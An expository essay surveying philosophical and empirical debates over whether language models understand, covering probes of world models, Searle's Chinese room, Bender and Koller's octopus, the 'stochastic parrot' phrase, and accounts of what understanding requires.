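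One of their tests compares the continuations a network allows after two routes to the same corner. If the network has a proper map, these should be the same, because a driver has the same ways to go on whichever route led there. A network trained on random journeys scored 100 per cent when the researchers compared only the next turn. It scored 50 per cent when they also compared longer continuations, a flaw that checking its directions one turn at a time would have missed.

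They also applied their tests to two Othello networks, one trained on computer-generated games of random legal moves and the other on championship games. When the researchers replaced some of a network's moves with other legal ones, the network trained on random games kept playing almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. This is probably because experts reach only a small share of the possible positions, so a network trained on their games has little need for a representation that works in all of them.

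The group's later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a network that learns to predict planets' orbits also learns anything like Newton's law of gravity. Johannes Kepler could predict planets' positions by describing their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with his law, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The group trained a network of 109 million weights on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, or 20 billion tokens. The network's predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit).

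The researchers then trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet. If it already contained Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough, but its forces were badly wrong. A program that searches for formulas to fit data found a different formula for the network's forces in each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), where *m*₁ is a mass, so it did not depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that worked directly from the true masses, positions and velocities.

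Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned piecemeal rules of thumb. They found something similar in Othello, where networks further trained to output the whole board often got squares wrong, but in ways that left the list of legal moves correct. This is in tension with the near-perfect probe results for Othello-GPT, but a probe shows that the network contains information about the board, whereas further training shows whether the network uses it in a new task.

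Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure with the planets to the design of the experiment. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. The network therefore began training with no information about which bins were close together in space. Its internal map of positions was still distorted after training, and a network cannot compute a force that depends on distance without representing distances accurately.

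Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers as inputs and added some noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many earlier positions the network could use. When it could use only the last two, probes could read the force from its activity with an R² of about 0.999. When it could use 100, the R² for the force fell to about 0.9, but probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. The network limited to two positions contained something like Newton's physics, while the one that could use 100 contained something like Kepler's geometry and made more accurate predictions.

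So the earlier result does not show that such networks cannot represent Newton's law, but it does support the main claim of model-based accounts, that predictive success does not settle what is happening inside a model. The Kepler network is also hard to dismiss as a set of unrelated shortcuts, since an ellipse is a good description of an orbit. It arguably grasps the shape of orbits but not the forces behind them. The evidence is weaker than for Othello-GPT, though, because it rests on probes, and the researchers had to know in advance what to look for. Also, neither network is a chatbot, and a chatbot's training text would have stated Newton's law in words many times.

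### Several mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to build a more specific model-based account. Like Chen and colleagues, they start from the idea that understanding means seeing connections, and they distinguish three tiers according to what a model connects:

- Conceptual understanding connects the different ways in which one thing can appear. An earlier Claude model had a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to descriptions in several languages and to pictures. When researchers forced this feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge.
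- State-of-the-world understanding connects things as they are in fact connected, such as the bridge and San Francisco. It also covers keeping track of a changing situation, as Othello-GPT does with the board.
- Principled understanding connects many facts through a single rule. The clock procedure does this for all 12,769 sums.

On this scheme the Dallas experiment belongs in the middle tier, since the model joins two facts about geography.

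Researchers can use the scheme to decide what to look for, but not to sort whole models into those that understand and those that don't. Beckmann and Queloz argue that a language model typically runs several mechanisms of very different quality in parallel, which combine to produce its output. Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway in a Claude model responds to "plays" and "sport" and favours sports in general, while another responds to the name and favours basketball. Memorised text and shallow associations also contribute. One group of researchers removed weights that matter for only a few inputs, and found that the model recited much less text word for word but kept most of its logical reasoning ability.

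A model can also contain the right procedure and still get the answer wrong because another mechanism overrides it. Researchers have found a circuit that correctly handles the logical form of simple arguments, alongside others that respond to whether the content is plausible. Models are more willing to accept a valid argument that all apples are fruits than an equally valid one that some apples are institutions. Having the right procedure is evidently not enough, so a model-based account of understanding also needs a standard for how reliably the system must use it.

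Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that people take mental shortcuts too, but people can notice these and override them in favour of a simpler, more general explanation. Beckmann and Queloz see little sign of such central control in language models. They therefore advise against trusting a model as one would trust a person with the same record, because one cannot tell from correct answers alone which mechanisms produced them.

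### From representation to understanding

Finding a representation inside a model does not by itself show that the model understands what it represents. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a climate model that simulates the movement of air. Jet streams form in the simulation, and a suitable program could locate them in the data, but nobody would say that the climate model understands jet streams. A system may not use the information that an outsider can extract from it. The interventions on Othello-GPT and Claude 3.5 Haiku are stronger evidence than probes alone because they test whether the model uses the information.

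A representation that drives behaviour may still represent the wrong thing. Block imagined a computer that predicts everything a philosopher will type by calculating the path of every particle in her body. It needs no stored conversations and applies a few general laws to every case. Yet Block thought it would be calculating the motion of particles, not doing philosophy. If he is right, a compact and principled procedure shows understanding only of what the procedure is about, which in this case is physics.

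In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Wu (2026) asks what else follows if we grant that a model has a meaningful representation and reasons with it. Wu imagines two systems with the same map of six places and the same method for finding routes. They give the same answer to every question about the map, including questions nobody has asked before. Both then receive complete reports about the connections between six other places. One draws a new map, while the other keeps using the old one because it has no means of making another. Questions about the first map could not have revealed this difference, however many were asked.

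If we know that a system has an accurate map and a sound search method, we can therefore credit it with the ability to find routes that nobody has tested, but not with the ability to make maps. Wu similarly distinguishes between learning a rule from a full description and working it out from examples, and between learning from supplied examples and choosing useful ones oneself. Remembering the rule later is another separate ability. A model may well have any of these abilities, but each needs its own evidence.

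For Othello-GPT, this means that the network represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves. It does not follow that the network could work out the rules of a different game from a record of play. The network that adds modulo 113 trained on 30 per cent of the sums and can do the rest, so one can credit it with that kind of addition in general. Whether it could identify some other operation from a few examples is a separate question. It did learn modular addition from examples, but Wu points out that the network and its training procedure achieved this together, and only the network is left when training ends.

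## The view that text alone cannot give a model meaning

Someone can accept all the findings about Othello-GPT's internal board and still deny that the network understands Othello. The network has only received strings such as "E3", and an accurate representation of the patterns in those strings need not be *about* discs or opponents. On this view, a chatbot's words for stones and bridges need not be about stones and bridges either. Its supporters disagree about what is missing. Some say it is a brain or something with the same powers, others the senses, and others a speaker with something to communicate.

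### A man in a room

The philosopher John Searle made the best-known argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), in response to a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger say no, although that isn't in the story. Schank's program could also answer no, because it contained information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story.

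Searle imagined doing the program's job himself:

1. He is alone in a locked room. He reads English but no Chinese, and to him Chinese writing is just meaningless squiggles.
2. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing. They then give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first by their shapes.
3. They give him a third batch, with more English rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back.
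4. Without his knowledge, they call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers, and the English rules the program.
5. He becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's.

Searle also answers questions about stories in English, and both sets of answers look equally good to the people outside. But he understands the English stories and doesn't understand the Chinese ones at all. He has everything that the program could give a computer, so he concludes that no computer understands Chinese just by running the program. In his terms, the program has syntax (rules for handling symbols by their shape) but no semantics (whatever makes the symbols stand for hamburgers or anything else).

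Searle argued that no program, however good, could be enough for understanding, whereas Block objected to a machine that looks up its replies. Searle considered a program that simulates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain, then replaced it with a man who opens and closes valves in a huge system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He held that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He thought that machines can think, because he counted the brain as a machine, and he allowed that other materials might have the same causal powers, though he could not say which powers these were.

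The most common response, which Searle called the systems reply, is that the whole system understands Chinese, and the man is only one part of it, along with the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese.

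This answer assumes that a person must understand whatever any system inside him understands. Computers give a reason to doubt that. A modern laptop cannot directly run a game written for a 1980s console, but it can run a program that simulates the console, and the simulated console can run the game. In the same way, the memorised rules might form a second system with abilities that the man himself lacks. Searle replied that the English-speaking part of the man knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese part knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But that describes what the man knows while he follows the rules, and the two sides disagree about whether the second system knows more. Searle's opponents can therefore fairly accuse him of begging the question, as he accused them.

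The story also relies on the image of a man with a rule book, which is misleading for a modern model. A model that uses all of its 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion multiplications and additions for each token. A man doing one per second by hand would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single token. This doesn't refute Searle, whose argument requires only that a man could follow the rules in principle, but it does weaken the intuition that we can tell immediately whether such a process could amount to understanding.

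### A dictionary with no way in

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this difficulty the symbol grounding problem. He asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each symbol they looked up would be defined by other symbols, and looking those up would lead only to more symbols.

A skilled code-breaker might learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts. But code-breakers already speak a language and know the kinds of things people write about, such as kings, grain and taxes. Harnad therefore asked the harder question of how anyone could learn Chinese from the dictionary as a *first* language. A language model seems to be in that position, since it starts with random weights.

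Harnad's solution was to connect some basic symbols to things that a system can recognise through its senses. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can then learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and will probably recognise the first zebra she sees. Harnad therefore required only enough direct links to the world to support the remaining words, but a model trained only on text has none.

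Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that the connections between words may supply much of their meaning. They argue that a word's meaning depends on the role its concept plays in relation to other concepts. "Checkmate", for example, gets its meaning from its connections with "king", "attack" and "legal move", and nobody could learn it just by looking at a chess king. They also point out that many meaningful terms "have no discernible referent at all" (quoted in Søgaard, 2025, *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*). Because conceptual roles consist of relations between internal states, Piantadosi and Hill conclude that researchers must examine those states to find out whether a model has meanings, and that its training data and training objective cannot settle the question.

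This reply works better for some words than for others. A person could master "prime number" through definitions and proofs. But someone who knew "red" only through other words, for example that it is a colour and that blood and ripe tomatoes are red, might still be unable to pick out the red cup on a table.

There is also evidence that relations between words carry more information about the world than one would expect from the dictionary story. A computer can represent each word as a list of numbers that works like a position on a map, with similarly used words close together. Researchers have made such maps separately from texts in different languages, and the maps are often so similar in shape that a program can rotate one to fit another. "Dog" then lands near the German "Hund", even though the program had no dictionary or translated sentences. Researchers have found similar matches between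 language models and models trained on images.

Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if the models had learned only how words relate to one another, but that goes too far. A stranger to a town could lay an English street map over a Chinese one and match the streets by their shape. The match would show that both maps fit the same town, but not that the stranger or either map had any contact with it. The finding does undermine the idea that a text-only system's symbols could equally well be about anything. The pattern of use greatly narrows down what the words could be about, although someone still has to supply the other map to match it against.

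Søgaard accepts part of this objection. He says a model has "weak" referential semantics if its words are linked to another representation of the world, such as an image model's, and that "strong" referential semantics would require a link to the world itself. He adds that people generally have no direct access to the world either, only to their own representations of it.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, turned the problem into an argument about language models in particular. They distinguish form, which is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, from meaning. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, or in symbols

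*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*

Here *E* is the set of expressions, *I* is the set of communicative intents, and *M* contains the pairs (*e*, *i*) in which someone can use *e* to convey *i*. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to get across, and it concerns something outside language. When a guest says "It's stuffy in here", the intent may be to get the host to open a particular window. Understanding the guest means working out the intent *i* from the expression *e*.

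The argument then runs as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents.
2. The text on which a language model trains contains only expressions.
3. A system cannot learn a relation from data that contain only one side of it.
4. Therefore a system that trains only on text cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller hold that a system trained only on text has "a priori no way to learn meaning". Their claim covers later models as well as those of 2020, so in their view more text or a larger network would make no difference.

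To illustrate the argument, they imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict how B will reply to A. O then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

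O manages small talk well. Then A invents a catapult for coconuts, sends instructions for building it and asks what B thinks. O does not know what a coconut or a rope is, but a vague compliment may satisfy A, who reads a meaning into it. Finally A writes that an angry bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with some sticks. O cannot help, and A discovers the deception.

Bender and Koller add evidence from children, who learn words largely by attending to the same thing as the adult speaking. Babies do not even learn the speech sounds of a language from television or radio alone. This shows that human infants need more than form, but a different kind of learner trained on trillions of words might not.

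Premise 3 is the weakest step. People often learn about things they cannot observe by observing their effects, and communicative intents do affect texts. A novel may report that a host opened a window after someone said "It's stuffy in here", or closed one after "It's freezing in here". A defender can reply that the report is just more text, and that readers learn from it only because they already know about windows. That may be right, but it does not follow from the definition of meaning alone, and it needs an argument about what a learner can extract from a large enough body of text.

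### Words borrowed from a community

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen question whether O's words lack a connection with the world. They draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the example of people who have heard only that Giuseppe Peano discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, which Richard Dedekind had found earlier. When these people say "Peano", they still refer to Peano, even though Dedekind fits their description, because they picked up the name from other people in a chain that leads back to Peano.

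A language model's training text has a history of the same kind. People who had handled coconuts wrote about them, and the model got the word from their writing. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this may be enough for the model's word to refer to coconuts, even though the model has never been near one. By the same reasoning, "coconut" refers to coconuts when O sends it to A.

On Kripke's account, someone who learns a name from others must also *intend* to use it for the same person they do. A critic who thinks models have no intentions can therefore reject the comparison.

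Even without that objection, reference is much easier to achieve than understanding. O could send a word that refers to coconuts without knowing whether they are edible. Søgaard raises this problem with two imaginary models trained on the same text. Both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because it connects doors with slamming and the other because it connects them with Benny. Their words have the same history, so inherited reference gives no reason to credit the first model with more understanding. Even the words of a model that had learned only that a capital letter often follows a full stop would inherit reference.

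Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald make a more modest claim, that a model's text can be "derivatively meaningful" because the model copies its words from people and arranges them in ways that depend on what made the original text intelligible. A library similarly contains meaningful sentences without understanding them. If a chatbot's output has meaning only in this way, a user can learn from it, but it is not evidence that the chatbot understands anything.

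### What happened to the test cases

Bender and Koller also tried their ideas on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the paper, they gave it prompts about the bear attack from their octopus thought experiment and some simple arithmetic, and it produced no correct or useful replies to either. One prompt was "Three plus five equals". A reader commenting on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Bender and Koller thought completing it correctly was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any language model trained only on text.

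That prediction was wrong. In May 2020, shortly before their paper appeared at a conference, OpenAI described GPT-3, a much larger model that had only been pretrained. Given a few worked examples, it correctly answered every two-digit addition problem in OpenAI's test and about 80 per cent of the three-digit ones. Its developers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit sums and found only 17, so memorised sums cannot explain most of the correct answers.

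Today's chatbots also handle the bear easily. They advise A not to run, to back away slowly, and to hold up the sticks to look bigger. If the bear attacks anyway, they explain that the best response depends on the species. This is weaker evidence than the arithmetic because their training text includes a great deal of advice about bears, while O had only the messages between two islanders. Chatbots have also been through post-training, so their success shows little about what text alone can teach. A fairer test would use an unfamiliar task, such as building a coconut catapult from whatever is on A's beach.

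How far these successes refute the argument depends on how much of it rests on performance. The octopus story suggests that a system without meaning will fail at tasks like these, so failure shows that it lacks meaning. If models succeed, a defender of the argument has to give up either the claim that they lack meaning or the claim that systems without meaning will fail.

*To Dissect an Octopus* takes the second course and calls the scenarios "illustrative, not diagnostic", so a correct answer about the bear would not refute the argument. A model could send A perfect advice without intending to help and without recovering what A meant. This position is consistent, but it gives up the most persuasive part of Bender and Koller's story, in which O's ignorance finally shows. An octopus that could always help A would be in the same position as the man in Searle's room, and readers who would credit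 the whole system in that room with understanding might well credit the octopus too.

The arithmetic result counts more strongly against a weaker version of the view, which holds that a model cannot learn from form alone to do what people do *by means of* meaning. GPT-3 is a counterexample for addition. For other abilities, researchers have to test the claim case by case.

### What "stochastic parrot" covers

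The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper largely about the costs and social risks of ever larger language models. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" seen in training, based on how likely they are to combine but "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means that chance plays a part.

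People have since used the phrase for several different claims. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* distinguishes seven, and they call for very different evidence:

- A claim about mechanism is that a model only records how often words follow one another. Studies of what happens inside models, such as the one that swapped Texas for California, refute it as a general description.
- A claim about robustness is that a model's apparent competence will collapse in unfamiliar situations. Anyone can test this, and the answer may differ between models and tasks.
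- A claim about social standing is that reasoning means giving reasons to others and answering for what one says, which a model cannot do. No improvement in performance would refute this, but it also does not show that a model fails to grasp how stones fall.

The post also lists claims that a model cannot update its beliefs, has no goals of its own, or lacks something like a soul. A commenter points out that the list omits grounding, which is central to the octopus story. Two people can therefore both call chatbots stochastic parrots while sharing almost no other beliefs about them.

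Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the original paper, has tried to limit the phrase. In *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot* (2026), she applies it to language models but not to "AI systems", the larger products built around them. She also rejects the idea that parroting means word-for-word playback. On her account, a model reuses shorter stretches of text according to how probable they are after what came before. She writes that the phrase was meant to name a logical error, in which people conclude that a fluent model must be intelligent because they associate fluent language with intelligence.

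That is the error Eliza exposed. But a conclusion can be true even if one argument for it is bad, and Hinton and Sutskever do not rely on that argument.

Bender herself goes further. In a lecture at Harvey Mudd College, reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she said that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". She compared it to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that answers any question with a stock phrase picked by a shake. Taken literally, this cannot be right, because no such toy could get every two-digit addition correct. She may have meant that nothing in the process is directed at truth. That reasonably describes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict false sentences as well as true ones, but not training that rewards a model for correct solutions to mathematical problems.

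The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) makes a similar point about the phrase, which dates from a time when this later training was new. Some who liked the image have also become more careful with it. *On Flocks* is by a writer who had extended it to "stochastic flocks" but has stopped using the parrot to describe agentic systems, in which models take actions as well as produce text.

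### Sixteen possible positions

These disputes overlap, and Søgaard separates them with four yes-or-no questions. Do language models grasp how expressions relate to one another, which he calls inferential semantics? Do their words refer to things because of the models' internal representations? Do their words refer to things because of outside connections, such as the history of the training text? Do outside connections provide reference only for chatbots, which have learned from human feedback?

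Four such questions allow 16 combinations of answers. Søgaard notes that arguably only 12 are possible, because nobody can consistently answer yes to both of the last two questions. He finds that people have defended only five, and he defends a sixth. The philosopher Patrick Butlin defended one of the five in 2021, arguing that chatbots can share people's concepts because they depend on what people tell them in conversation.

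| Position | How words relate | Reference from inside | Reference from outside | Defended by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | Searle; Bender and Koller |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | Piantadosi and Hill |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Søgaard, in earlier work |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Mandelkern and Linzen |
| 5 | Yes | No | Chatbots only | Butlin |
| 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Søgaard |

Søgaard suspects that those in the first row would move to the second if pressed. Language models do very well on tests of whether one sentence implies another, such as whether "she bought a car" implies "she bought a vehicle", and they are too small to have memorised every such case. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether to call this ability syntax or semantics.

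Søgaard objects to Butlin's view by imagining a language model that is already so good at dialogue that training on feedback changes none of its weights. The resulting chatbot is identical to the original model, yet on Butlin's view only the chatbot's words refer. Søgaard finds it absurd that, if people shared copies of both online, some copies would understand language and others would not, although nobody could tell them apart by examining them.

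An externalist can deny that two systems with the same abilities must mean the same things by their words. Externalists have long accepted that two people with identical brains can mean different things by the same word, just as a perfect copy of a banknote is still a forgery because of where it came from. The thought experiment is more convincing about understanding than about reference, because it seems odd to say that only one of two systems understands a subject when both can do all the same things.

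Søgaard's sixth position combines both sources of reference. A model's word for a colour may refer because the model's internal map of colours matches the way people see them, while a proper name may refer because of the chain of speakers behind it. This is more plausible than a single answer for the whole vocabulary, and it fits the fact that understanding is always of something. But Søgaard does not ask whether a model has communicative intents or can recognise them in others. Bender and Koller could therefore accept all three yeses in the last row and still deny that a model has meaning in their sense.

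### Models that train on images and actions

Many current models learn from more than text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "LLM" for large models that may process images, computer code and tool commands as well as ordinary language. Whether these other inputs can give a model meaning depends on which argument against learning from text alone one accepts.

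Searle argued that adding a camera and motors would not give a computer understanding. In answer to what he called the robot reply, he imagined himself in the head of a robot, doing the work of its computer. Some of the Chinese symbols that reach him now come from the robot's camera, and some that he hands back move its legs, but he doesn't know this and follows the rules as before. The same argument applies to a model that takes in images, since they enter it as numbers, much as text does. However, as in his answer to the systems reply, Searle infers that the whole robot fails to understand from the fact that the man inside does. A person can recognize a zebra even though signals from the eye reach the brain as nerve impulses and no single nerve cell knows that they come from a zebra.

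Training on captioned pictures makes Harnad's problem smaller. A model trained this way can connect "zebra" with the look of zebras, and anyone can test this with a new photograph. Words for things that pictures don't capture, such as the weight of a stone or the smell of smoke, remain ungrounded.

Bender and Koller's conclusion covers only systems trained on form alone, so it does not directly apply to these models. Their own programming example shows what such training leaves out. They imagined a model trained on a vast number of Java programs that never sees what any of them does when it runs. They thought it unreasonable to expect this model to work out a program's output, because the text of a program does not contain its effects. Post-training that rewards working programs makes those effects part of the training, and a chatbot with tools can read what its program returns. When the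 program for the falling stone returns 44.1, the model receives the actual effect of the code it wrote, though it still has no contact with a stone.

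## The view that "understanding" must be specified first

Whether a chatbot can understand falling bodies without ever encountering a stone depends on what understanding requires, and no further fact about the chatbot will settle that. Some researchers conclude that the question "Does it understand?" is incomplete until "understanding" is specified. According to van Duijn and colleagues, Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that the question may have no single answer and that language models force people to distinguish between kinds of understanding.

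### Two accounts and two possible extra requirements

Chen and colleagues propose that anyone who claims a system understands something should specify what they mean by "understanding". They should choose a core account, which may be model-based, ability-based or a mixture, and then say whether they add either of two requirements.

Understanding may require the right causal history. Suppose a network sorts photographs, some of them into "class 949". Researchers can measure how accurately it sorts and which features it responds to. To learn that class 949 means *strawberries*, they would look at the training photographs and at what the people who labelled them had in mind. Chen and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that has had many sessions with a patient called Alex. Another patient, Alex B., whom the system has never dealt with, is so similar that sessions with her would have left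 it in exactly the same internal state. Anyone who says that it understands Alex but not Alex B. is relying on its history, because its internal state would be the same in either case.

The other possible requirement is subjective experience. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Turner, a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is, meaning that the girl hasn't felt it yet. But experience may matter only as a cause of understanding. Perhaps people must have loved to form an adequate idea of love, but the understanding consists in the idea. There is also no accepted way to measure experience, so nobody can currently check a claim that depends on this requirement.

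Whether chatbots understand anything can be answered once "understanding" is defined. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) says understanding requires an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, stable principles that connect the model to what it represents, and reliable prediction. Freeborn argues that current systems often meet this standard, but that their understanding is "fractured" and falls short of the scientific ideal, partly because it does little to unify what they have learned.

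### A table and a formula

The two systems that predict how far an object falls show how much the answer depends on which account of understanding is used. Chen and colleagues call the table LOOK-UP and the formula EQUATION. LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent of the test right, and EQUATION gets 76 per cent.

On a model-based account, which treats test scores only as evidence of understanding, EQUATION understands more. LOOK-UP may store 4.9 metres for one second and 19.6 metres for two, but nothing in it relates the two entries, whereas EQUATION's formula makes the distance depend on the square of the time.

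On an ability-based account, the verdict depends on the ability in question. LOOK-UP is better at this particular test, but EQUATION is better at predicting falls in general. If LOOK-UP stores only whole seconds and someone asks about 2.5 seconds, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP returns nothing.

A programmer could patch LOOK-UP to answer a question about 2.5 seconds by averaging its entries for two and three seconds. If air resistance is negligible, it would return about 31.9 metres, which is 4 per cent too much. On an ability-based account, the patched table would have slightly more understanding. The same might be true on a model-based account, since drawing straight lines between the entries is a crude representation of how distance depends on time. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the two accounts converge in practice, and this case suggests that they sometimes do.

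EQUATION is also easy to overestimate. Its only input is a number of seconds, so it cannot calculate how far the stone would fall on the Moon unless somebody replaces 9.8 with 1.6. By Woodward's standard, a person who knows to make that change understands more than EQUATION does.

The two systems are harder to compare if understanding requires a certain kind of history. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, it has a direct link to falling objects, including the effects of air resistance, and might count as understanding those falls but not gravity. Chen and colleagues don't say where EQUATION came from, though its accuracy suggests that measurements shaped it at some point. If understanding requires experience, neither system qualifies, since nobody supposes that either feels anything.

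### Words that were made for people

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, urges similar care with "knows" and "believes". In his example, Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says Burundi. She gets the same answer from BOT, a simple program built on a language model. Bob is trying to tell Alice something, and if she doubted him, he could look at a map or ask somebody. BOT can do neither. At most, its model "knows" which words are likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is", and Shanahan considers it a serious mistake to confuse this with knowing where Burundi is. Similarly, someone can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state a fact that anyone could know.

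The nursery rhyme shows that predicting words need not involve knowing a fact, but it doesn't show that prediction never does. In the Dallas experiment, a model's prediction of "Austin" depended on an internal representation of Texas, the state Dallas is in.

Shanahan considers it harmless to say that a phone thinks we are in the car park, because nobody takes this everyday shorthand literally. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, in which we make sense of a thing by treating it as if it were a rational agent. Shanahan worries that chatbots are so convincing that people forget they are using shorthand. Researchers can make the same mistake. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of articles and found that human terms for language models are common and increasingly so. They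 consider the terms often useful but think that using them narrows research, for example by encouraging people to evaluate models with tests designed for humans.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that the earlier statement that language models do not literally have beliefs was shorthand for a claim about how the word "belief" is used. The word does not always fit when a chatbot says something, even where it would fit if a person said the same thing. Shanahan rejects some readers' interpretation that a chatbot is *just* a next-token predictor and therefore cannot have beliefs. Shanahan also regrets having written that many tasks can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, and would now write "cast as".

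On this view, the word "belief" fits some systems better than others. If you ask a friend whether a pot is full, she can walk over, look in and change her mind. For Shanahan, the word originally belongs to scenes like this. A chatbot limited to text cannot go and look. Using the word requires less caution with systems that take in images, retrieve web pages or run programs, and less still with robots. The word therefore fits many current chatbots better than it fit BOT, since a user can show them a photograph of the pot and they can search for a map of Rwanda.

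Shanahan's pot example may be too strict a test for some subjects. Checking whether 113 is a prime number doesn't require going anywhere, and a system that can run a program can do it. A friend on the telephone can't look into the pot either, yet we don't doubt that she has beliefs about it. Shanahan could reply that the friend has looked into other pots throughout her life.

### Attributing understanding because it helps

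Van Dijk's *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines* (2025) reprints a 2023 paper, written with three colleagues, that also starts from Dennett but reaches a more permissive conclusion. When a woman runs towards a bus stop, we suppose that she wants to catch the bus and can predict that she will wave to the driver. We can't observe her desire and know nothing about the state of her brain, but we are justified in attributing the desire to her because doing so lets us predict her behaviour.

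The same test applies to machines. Engineers who want to land a rover on Mars do better to use physics than to attribute desires to the rover. But saying that a chatbot has confused two people with the same name is often easier than describing its weights, and doing so tells the user what to clarify. Van Dijk therefore asks when it is useful to treat a system as understanding something, without claiming that people ought to do so. Scientists may have good reason not to, because their explanations must also be simple, cover many cases and fit findings from other fields.

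The test gives sensible results when applied to particular predictions. A user who assumes that a chatbot understands falling bodies will expect it to correct her when she wrongly says that a stone falls twice as far in twice the time. If it does, and keeps doing so when she varies the mistake, the assumption is useful for predicting its answers. In other cases, assuming that a chatbot understands as a person would is misleading. A pupil who adds 36 and 59 and explains that she carried the one probably did, but Claude 3.5 Haiku gave that explanation after using a different method.

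But usefulness is a looser standard than prediction. Van Dijk also counts the comfort people may draw from a virtual friend as pragmatic value, and Eliza would pass on that measure. Block's machine would pass even the prediction test, since treating it as Aunt Bertha would predict its conversation very well. Van Dijk argues that claims about "real" understanding are about states nobody can observe from outside. That may be true of experience, but on a model-based account researchers can look for understanding inside a network, and have done so.

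### Functional and human-like understanding

Lin draws a simpler distinction between functional understanding, which is roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, and human-like understanding, which also involves a body and experience. Lin credits current models with a good deal of functional understanding in limited areas, because they generalise systematically, pick up new tasks from examples in the prompt and reason in several steps. But they lack the body, continuous learning and stable internal state that human-like understanding would need.

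Some people who confuse the two take a fluent, friendly style as a sign of beliefs and feelings, while others take the lack of a body as proof that a model has no access to meaning at all. Lin would instead ask which tasks a system can do reliably and what kinds of agency people are tacitly attributing to it, much as Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think.

The mistake can appear in editorial policies. The publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science tell authors that language models are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin objects that this makes a sweeping theory about minds part of the policy, and says it would be better to name the tasks that raise concern.

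The distinction is useful for policies like these, but "human-like" covers several things, and it is possible to have some without the others. A person with severe amnesia may form no new lasting memories and still understand English. Functional understanding is also close to what an ability-based account requires, so Block could complain that Lin has already taken sides.

### What is left to disagree about

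The philosopher David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) offers a way to tell whether a dispute is only about a word. The parties stop using the word and look for a remaining disagreement whose resolution would at least partly settle the original dispute. If there is none, the dispute was probably verbal.

By this test, the two scientists' dispute over LOOK-UP and EQUATION is verbal, because they already agree on the scores and how each system works.

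Much of the dispute about chatbots remains after people specify what they mean by "understanding". People who expect a chatbot to cope with an unfamiliar problem still disagree with those who expect it to fail. People who expect to find a general procedure inside it also still disagree with those who expect a collection of shortcuts. But if two people differ only over whether understanding requires contact with real objects, such as stones, their disagreement may disappear unless one of them can say what the contact would change.

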